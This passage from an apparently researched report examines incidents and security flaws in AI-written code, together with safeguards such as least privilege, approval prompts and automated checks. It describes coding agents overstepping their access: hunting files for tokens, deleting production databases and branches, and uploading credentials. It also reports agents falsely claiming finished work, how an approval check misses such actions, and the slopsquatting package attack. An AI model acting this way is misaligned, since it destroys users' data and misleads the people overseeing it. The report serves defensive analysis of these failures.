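The factor may be too high, because the developers volunteered and chose when to let the agent write everything. They may have given it whole login pages and made small text edits themselves. The overall rate is also surprisingly low, at 0.13. If that rate covers all the lines together, the agent-written commits supplied at most about 6% of them, although such work made up 41% of sessions. The other commits must then have been much larger. Some may have contained copied libraries or data files, which would lower the findings per line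 without making anyone's own code safer.

Khosravani and Mockus also compared AI and human commits, and their results favour AI. For each commit in which a person fixed a bug, they found the previous change to the same file. They then divided each AI agent's share of those previous changes by its share of all commits in the project. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, a ratio of 0.33 would mean it made about 10% of the changes that came just before a human bug fix.

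Khosravani and Mockus read this as evidence that AI commits do not systematically introduce more defects. It supports that, but they counted only fixes made by people, and agents also do a lot of fixing. Bug-fix keywords appeared in the messages of 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of people's commits in the same projects. If agents fix most of the bugs that agents introduce, the count misses most of those bugs. There has also been less time to find and fix bugs in recent commits.

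They also found that developers entirely undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, while OpenHands did somewhat worse than people, at 1.38% against 1.03%. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares likely AI code with matched human code and is less favourable to AI. It reports that commits involving AI are smaller but need more follow-up changes. This does not directly contradict the bug-fix ratios, because a follow-up change need not be a repair.

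The bug-fix ratios also do not contradict the Semgrep findings, because AI code could have fewer bugs that annoy users but more unnoticed flaws that help attackers.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI pull requests that nobody commented on and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A pull request that fixes one flaw and adds another also counts as no change, and most small edits would cause no net change no matter who made them.

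### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI commits

Repository scans find possible flaws, while published advisories normally describe confirmed ones. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab tries to identify which of those confirmed flaws came from AI code. Its tracker includes CVE-2026-32021, a flaw in the open-source agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw kept a list of people allowed to use it through a chat service, but it also accepted display names, which anyone can change. A stranger could get in by using an approved person's ID as a display name.

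The tracker's methods page, Vibe Security Radar, describes how the lab works backwards from the repair:

1. A program collects public advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines.
3. It searches that earlier commit for signatures of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author.
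4. A language model then studies the flaw and judges whether the commit really caused it.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* reports that the lab had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools by 24 March 2026 and rated 43 of them high or critical. The lab had scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace at most about 11,200, because only 24% came with a fix.

Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, warned against reading the count as a ratio. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao calls an earlier total of 74 a lower bound and estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher. Zhao bases the estimate on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories but only about 20 with clear AI traces. The estimate assumes that AI wrote many of OpenClaw's other flaws and that AI use is about as hard to detect in other projects. Both are reasonable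 guesses. Even ten times 78 would be less than 2% of the advisories scanned, but old human code has had many more years to collect advisories.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the lab found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The count could have risen this quickly without AI code getting worse. AI's share of commits in the projects that Khosravani and Mockus studied roughly quadrupled between December and March, and by then AI tools were finding flaws faster in all kinds of software. A single project can also affect the count, since OpenClaw supplied about a quarter of the 74 cases.

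The comparison between tools is even less reliable. Zhao says that Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so a tool that leaves no signature appears to cause no cases.

Finding the commit that introduced a flaw does not always show what caused it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes agents that copy flaws already present in a project. If a person wrote one unsafe database query and an agent later imitates it in five new files, `git blame` correctly traces five flaws to the agent. But the agent might have written safe queries if the old one had not been there, and a new human colleague might have copied it too.

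The method also needs public code and a public fix, so it could not cover the failures at Amazon, Meta or PocketOS, which happened on private systems and did not come from a flaw in published software.

### Packages that do not exist

AI tools can create a different kind of security hole when they recommend software packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name.

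Suppose an assistant writes a program that uses a package called `fast-csv-tools`, which does not exist, and tells the user to install it. Normally the installation fails with an error message, and the user loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask the same AI models common programming questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malicious packages under those names. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs with the user's permissions and can read any credentials stored on the computer. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Because there is no longer an error message, the user has to know the package or look up who published it to notice the mistake.

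In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages against the registries' lists. Commercial models invented 5.2% of their packages on average, and open models invented 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

An attacker needs invented names that recur, so the researchers repeated some of the questions ten times. 43% of the invented names appeared again every time, and 39% never did. Many of the names are therefore predictable enough to be worth registering.

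These figures come from older models that answered without checking anything. A current agent can look up a package before installing it, so the rate is probably much lower now. But an agent may also run the installation itself, without anyone reading the package's name.

The best-known installations of a package whose name AI models had made up did no harm. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often recommended a package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist under that name, and published an empty one. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and a project from the Chinese company Alibaba included it in its installation instructions. Automated systems also download packages, so the download count does not show how many people installed it. The experiment shows that an attacker could get a package installed this way, but neither Lanyado nor Spracklen's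 team documented a victim.

### Surveys in which most companies report AI incidents

Three surveys from 2026 produced much higher numbers than the repository studies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the newest. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The other two are New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), with Hanover Research, and Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), with Censuswide.

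| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex software | An incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months | 81% |
| New Relic | Monitoring | US technology leaders at medium-sized and large companies that use AI in software engineering | A production failure tied to AI-generated code in the past six months | 82% |
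| Qodo | Code review | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders at large companies | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% |

Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey found. Sponsors help decide what a survey asks and which result becomes the headline, and a company that sells debugging tools would have little reason to publicize a survey that found debugging was going well. However, outside research firms collected the answers, and the sponsors' interest does not make those answers false.

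The larger problem is that all three results count companies with at least one incident, and a large company makes thousands of AI-assisted changes that could each cause one. Suppose each company made 10,000 such changes in six months and one in 6,000 caused an incident. About 81% of the companies would then have at least one incident, the same share as in Undo's survey, even though almost none of the changes caused one. A survey that asked the same leaders about incidents linked to code written by human engineers would probably also get a figure close to 100%.

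"Linked to" and "AI-related" are loose terms, too. They could cover an outage that began with unread AI code or one in which an engineer had used an assistant only to write a harmless comment. Qodo makes a stronger claim, that AI-generated code directly caused a complete outage at one company in four. That result depends on how carefully each company investigated, which is impossible to check with a survey. The three surveys had similar results, but their respondents and questions were also similar, so they could all share the same error.

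In New Relic's survey, 94% of the leaders rate AI code as better than human code when they review it, yet 78% report more incidents once it is in use. Automation bias could explain this, but so could a much larger volume of AI code, even if that code were slightly better than human code. New Relic did not compare incidents with the number of changes, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

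### Whether anyone understood the code

Almost none of these data record whether the person responsible understood the code. A CVE traced to Claude Code may come from a vibe coder who never opened the file or from an expert who read every line and missed a subtle mistake. Both commits carry the same signature, although only the vibe coder used the tool incompetently.

Two of the surveys included questions about understanding or checking code. The leaders Undo surveyed said 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and 62% of those New Relic surveyed said their teams ship AI code without verifying it line by line. These figures are managers' impressions of other people's work, and neither survey links such code to the incidents. Many teams also don't fully understand code that a colleague wrote, and a good set of tests may be a better check than reading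 every line.

The share of code that an agent wrote is a poor measure of whether the user understood it. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, whether or not anyone read it. When they had a language model classify users' behavior, the most common type even in these sessions was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent's work in detail. Users in these sessions objected to the agent's output after nearly half of their prompts, about as often as in other sessions.

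Their recordings could still help answer the question, because they include the prompts people typed before each commit. Requests to explain existing code or behaviour made up 18.2% of all prompts. If commits that followed such requests had fewer security findings than similar commits without them, that would be some evidence that understanding the code matters, not just the choice of tool.

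## Who was at fault, and which safeguards would have helped

Grigorev blamed himself for his lost database, Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, and Amazon blamed its access settings. People usually blame such failures on the user, the tool or the organisation. Some safety researchers think an inquiry should not end by naming a culprit.

### The person using the tool

The case for blaming the user is that they chose the tool, gave it access and accepted its work. `terraform destroy` deletes whatever is in Terraform's record, no matter who runs it. A program cannot be held accountable, so if the person running it isn't either, nobody has much reason to check what it does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly insists that a human must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

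This argument is convincing for Grigorev, who could have checked and admits it, but weak for Lemkin, who did not know enough to ask whether his preview shared the live database. A maker that leaves out a safeguard, such as the guard on a power saw, bears some of the blame for misuse, even though people can misuse any tool. Railway's API, for example, lacked the deletion delay that its website had.

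### The tool and its maker

Sometimes an agent takes initiative that the user did not intend, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's internal incident log. Agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations, which usually change a database's structure, on a production database. In another example, an agent hits a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, which is almost exactly what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic had described overeager behaviour in its published safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

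The tools can also lead users to trust them too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw an agent report a task as finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

The PocketOS deletion required a powerful token within the agent's reach, so some of the fault may lie with whoever left it there. Defenders of the tools can argue that agents are well known to search for passwords, but a vibe coder who has seen only the advertising is less likely to know this than an engineer who reads safety reports. A company that knows its model sometimes does this should try to prevent it. Anthropic has built a check that blocks such searches in Claude Code, but Crane was running the model in Cursor.

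### The organisation

Hanna and Muldowney's essay *Why is Everything Breaking?*, published on 1 December 2026, blames the November outages less on AI-written code than on the kind of company that pushes AI. They argue that such companies reward fast work, cut staff and build up technical debt, which is code written quickly, with shortcuts and little documentation, that will cause trouble later. Managers rarely get extra staff to clean it up. People who leave take unwritten knowledge of the old systems with them, and those who remain have too little time to maintain those systems, which can then break even if AI wrote none of the new code.

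An example from Amazon gives some support to the point about incentives. *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes KiroRank, a leaderboard of AI use that Amazon employees built. Some employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb it. Amazon shut it down in May and said it was a test version that only some employees used.

But Hanna and Muldowney do not show that staff cuts or technical debt caused any particular outage. They expect private companies to hide the causes, which is reasonable but makes their explanation hard to test. The flight halt does not fit that explanation well, because the trouble began while the FAA was reducing its technical debt, though perhaps many years late, by having a contractor replace old copper lines. The argument also does little to explain Grigorev's case, since he worked alone and had no manager to hurry him. It is most useful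 as a possible explanation of why a large company has nobody available who knows enough to check a change.

### Human error as a starting point

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher known for work on aviation accidents, argues that an inquiry should start with "human error" rather than end with it, and should ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied medical accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a serious accident happens only when several smaller failures combine. He also argued that complex systems always contain some of these failures, and that hindsight makes the last human action look more obviously wrong than it was.

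Grigorev approved the destroy command that deleted the DataTalks.Club database. If an inquiry stopped there, it could recommend only that he take more care. Asking why he approved it leads to the swapped state file, the disabled prompts and the backups that disappeared with the database, all of which he could change.

Dekker and Cook's approach seems the most useful for preventing the next failure, because it finds things that people can change. However, it could leave nobody responsible. A company can avoid responsibility by blaming "the system" as easily as by blaming "user error", and some people skip checks they could easily make, as one of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted doing. An inquiry can address this by looking for causes first and assigning responsibility afterwards.

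A sensible rule is that whoever could most easily have prevented the loss should bear it. At PocketOS that was probably Railway, which already had the delay needed to prevent it. In the Cost Explorer outage it was Amazon, as the employer, and at DataTalks.Club it was Grigorev.

### What each safeguard stops

**Least privilege** limits the damage an agent can do, however badly it reasons. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. An organisation can also route requests through a proxy, a program that adds the credential after the request leaves the agent, so the agent never holds it. With either measure, the PocketOS agent would probably not have found a working token in an old file. Least privilege helps less when the job requires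 a dangerous permission, such as permission to delete old databases.

**Separating staging from production** means giving each its own database and credentials, so a mistake in staging cannot affect production. This would have saved Lemkin's records. It cannot catch a fault that appears only on the live system, like the defect Microsoft missed because it tested mainly on weaker machines.

**Delayed deletion** gives customers time to undo a mistake, even if they did not understand the software beforehand. But it may not cover all of their data. Railway's version, for example, does not cover the tables inside a volume.

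**Backups held elsewhere** are kept in another account or with another company, under credentials the agent cannot reach, so no single command can delete both the data and the backup. The owner still loses whatever changed after the last copy. Backups do not help with a data exposure, because restoring data does not make it private again.

**A second reviewer** can stop a bad change if they know something the author does not, but the wait for a review can be long. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, the longest of the five agents it compared. Only some of the pull requests had review records, and they presumably spent most of that time waiting to be read.

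**Automated security tests** run on every change and block it if a test fails, but somebody has to think of each test first. For Ben's sports club, a test could register as a stranger, request the whole membership table from the database and fail if it received anyone else's row. This would expose the mistake, which can't be seen on his profile page. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends fixed checks of this kind on code, permissions and secrets, because human judgment should not be the only control.

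**Practice environments** let an agent try an action without doing harm. Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for AI agents at AWS, told Lichtenberg that an agent without one will either act cautiously or take actions that AWS considers very risky. Research at AWS found that an agent that reasons for a long time without checking the real system forms increasingly inaccurate assumptions, then issues commands based on them. The PocketOS agent made such an assumption about staging. In a practice environment, the agent could have run the deletion and seen what disappeared. But a rehearsal cannot reveal a danger that exists only in the live system. Grigorev's destroy command would have worked as intended on a copy with the record he thought was loaded.

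Few organisations have published what these safeguards cost, so most of the costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Failures it would probably have prevented or limited | Cost in time and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Cost Explorer, PocketOS | Someone has to list each agent's permissions and update them. Work sometimes stops until a person grants access. |
| Separate staging and production | SaaStr | Hours for a small app, but continuing work for a large company that has to keep the two alike. |
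| Delayed deletion | PocketOS | Almost none for the customer. The host has to build it and store the data for longer. |
| Backups held elsewhere | PocketOS, DataTalks.Club | About a day to set up for a small firm, plus storage and regular tests. |
| A second reviewer | Cost Explorer, and perhaps Amazon's wiki incident | Minutes to hours of a colleague's time for each change, and often a longer wait. |
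| Automated security tests | Apps with open databases | Hours to write, minutes to run, and staff time to deal with false alarms. |
| Practice environments | Cost Explorer, PocketOS | Days or weeks to set up for a complicated system, then regular upkeep. |

According to Anthropic, a sandbox, which is an isolated space where an agent can work, takes effort to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. This helps explain why people skip sandboxes even though they are effective.

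Wrong advice, like the advice from Amazon's old wiki page, needs a different remedy. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. A citation with a date takes a few seconds to read and might have made the engineer suspicious.

For someone like Lemkin, the most valuable safeguards are those the hosting company switches on by default.

### How often people approve without reading

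An approval prompt seems like a low-effort safeguard because the agent stops, describes a command and waits for the user to click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they pay attention to some requests, though they may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

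Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as Bainbridge would have expected.

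The testers had no data of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. People would presumably be more careful with their own live systems. But even if they rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or connecting to outside services. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of these actions are usually harmless, but 21% of all the developers often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files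 without close review.

Warnings may not help much either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the link remained.

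Many approval prompts give the user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user approval played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which an ordinary user could understand without understanding the command.

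Even a careful reviewer can miss a dangerous change if they lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who does not know that a volume holds the backups may approve a request to delete it, even after reading the request three times. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount agents write. Requiring approval from a second person who doesn't know the system adds delay but little protection, and may create a false sense of safety.

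Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed between the old and new code, less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. They may just be more careful people, but a diff also gives them something specific to check.

### Whether AI checks do better

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total only to 943. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this check the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams, in place of most approval prompts.

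The check is a separate AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. If the check blocks a command, the agent tries to find a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

An earlier version of the check did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic tested it on 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

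That weakness would have mattered in Grigorev's case, because he agreed to the destroy command. The check's input would have included his agreement but not the contents of the state file, since it excludes the results of the agent's commands, so the check might well have let the command through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, although its own experiment suggests that many will do this badly.

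Reviewing a whole program is harder than checking a single command, but *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers will replace human ones there too. A person usually reads only the lines that changed, while an AI agent can also read the full file, its history, the tests and the documentation. It can then write and test a fix, and it is equally careful at any hour.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best AI reviewers caught about a third of known defects, and recommends that they assist human reviewers rather than decide what to merge. About 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the defects. Someone who cannot read the code might assume from the useful comments that the review had been thorough.

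These results probably understate what AI reviewers can do now, because one of the systems tested was built on GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released better models. Even a reviewer that catches a third of the problems is much better than Lemkin reading the code himself, since he could have caught almost none. An operator who cannot judge code should therefore use an AI reviewer, which will probably keep improving.

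For a team with skilled reviewers, adding an AI reviewer is likely to catch more defects than replacing people with one. Suppose a person catches half of the defects, an AI reviewer catches a third, and they miss defects independently. Replacing the person with the AI reviewer would lower the share caught from half to a third, while using both would raise it to 1 − (1/2 × 2/3), or two thirds. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code from human reviews, which suggests that a team gains something by using both.

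Adding an AI reviewer also takes time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company. Developers there acted on many of the automated comments, but some comments were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer on average to close.

An AI reviewer can detect that the sports club's table has no access rule. Like the platform, it cannot determine whether members should be able to see one another's phone numbers, but it can at least prompt Ben to decide.

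### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies have mostly advised people to limit what AI tools can do. In March 2026, the NCSC's Dave Chismon wrote that AI-generated code posed intolerable risks for many organisations, but he expected its use to grow anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists his proposals, which include AI review of all code regardless of who wrote it, fixed rules on what code may do, and hosting platforms that contain the damage from bad code. These measures would protect a vibe coder who knows nothing about security, if toolmakers and hosting companies adopt them.

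On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance with five other agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend testing agents in a sandbox, extending their access gradually, being able to reverse their actions, and keeping logs that the agents cannot alter.

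The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Network egress is sending data out of the organisation. This advice fits the evidence on approval fatigue fairly well, because a person is more likely to read each prompt when there are two a day than when there are two hundred.

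The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance was still in preparation. According to Turner, the agency advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing the controls, and not to rely on prompts alone. They may want to run early experiments in office hours, when staff can watch. They should also be able to stop an agent immediately by cutting its network connections. Stopping the agent this way could limit a long series of mistakes, but it would come too late to prevent a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

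Other NCSC advice is relevant to the rushed patches of November. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC warned that finding more flaws can make security worse if a team has no process for ranking and fixing them. In 2025, the public catalogue gained more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, while CISA listed only about 400 as newly exploited.

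Much of this advice is for organisations with security staff, which a one-person business does not have. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals simpler advice: keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and review the agents' actions. Grigorev and Crane could have followed it by keeping their agents' work and credentials away from production. Lemkin could have followed it only by keeping real records out of his application, because Replit did not yet offer him a separate test database.
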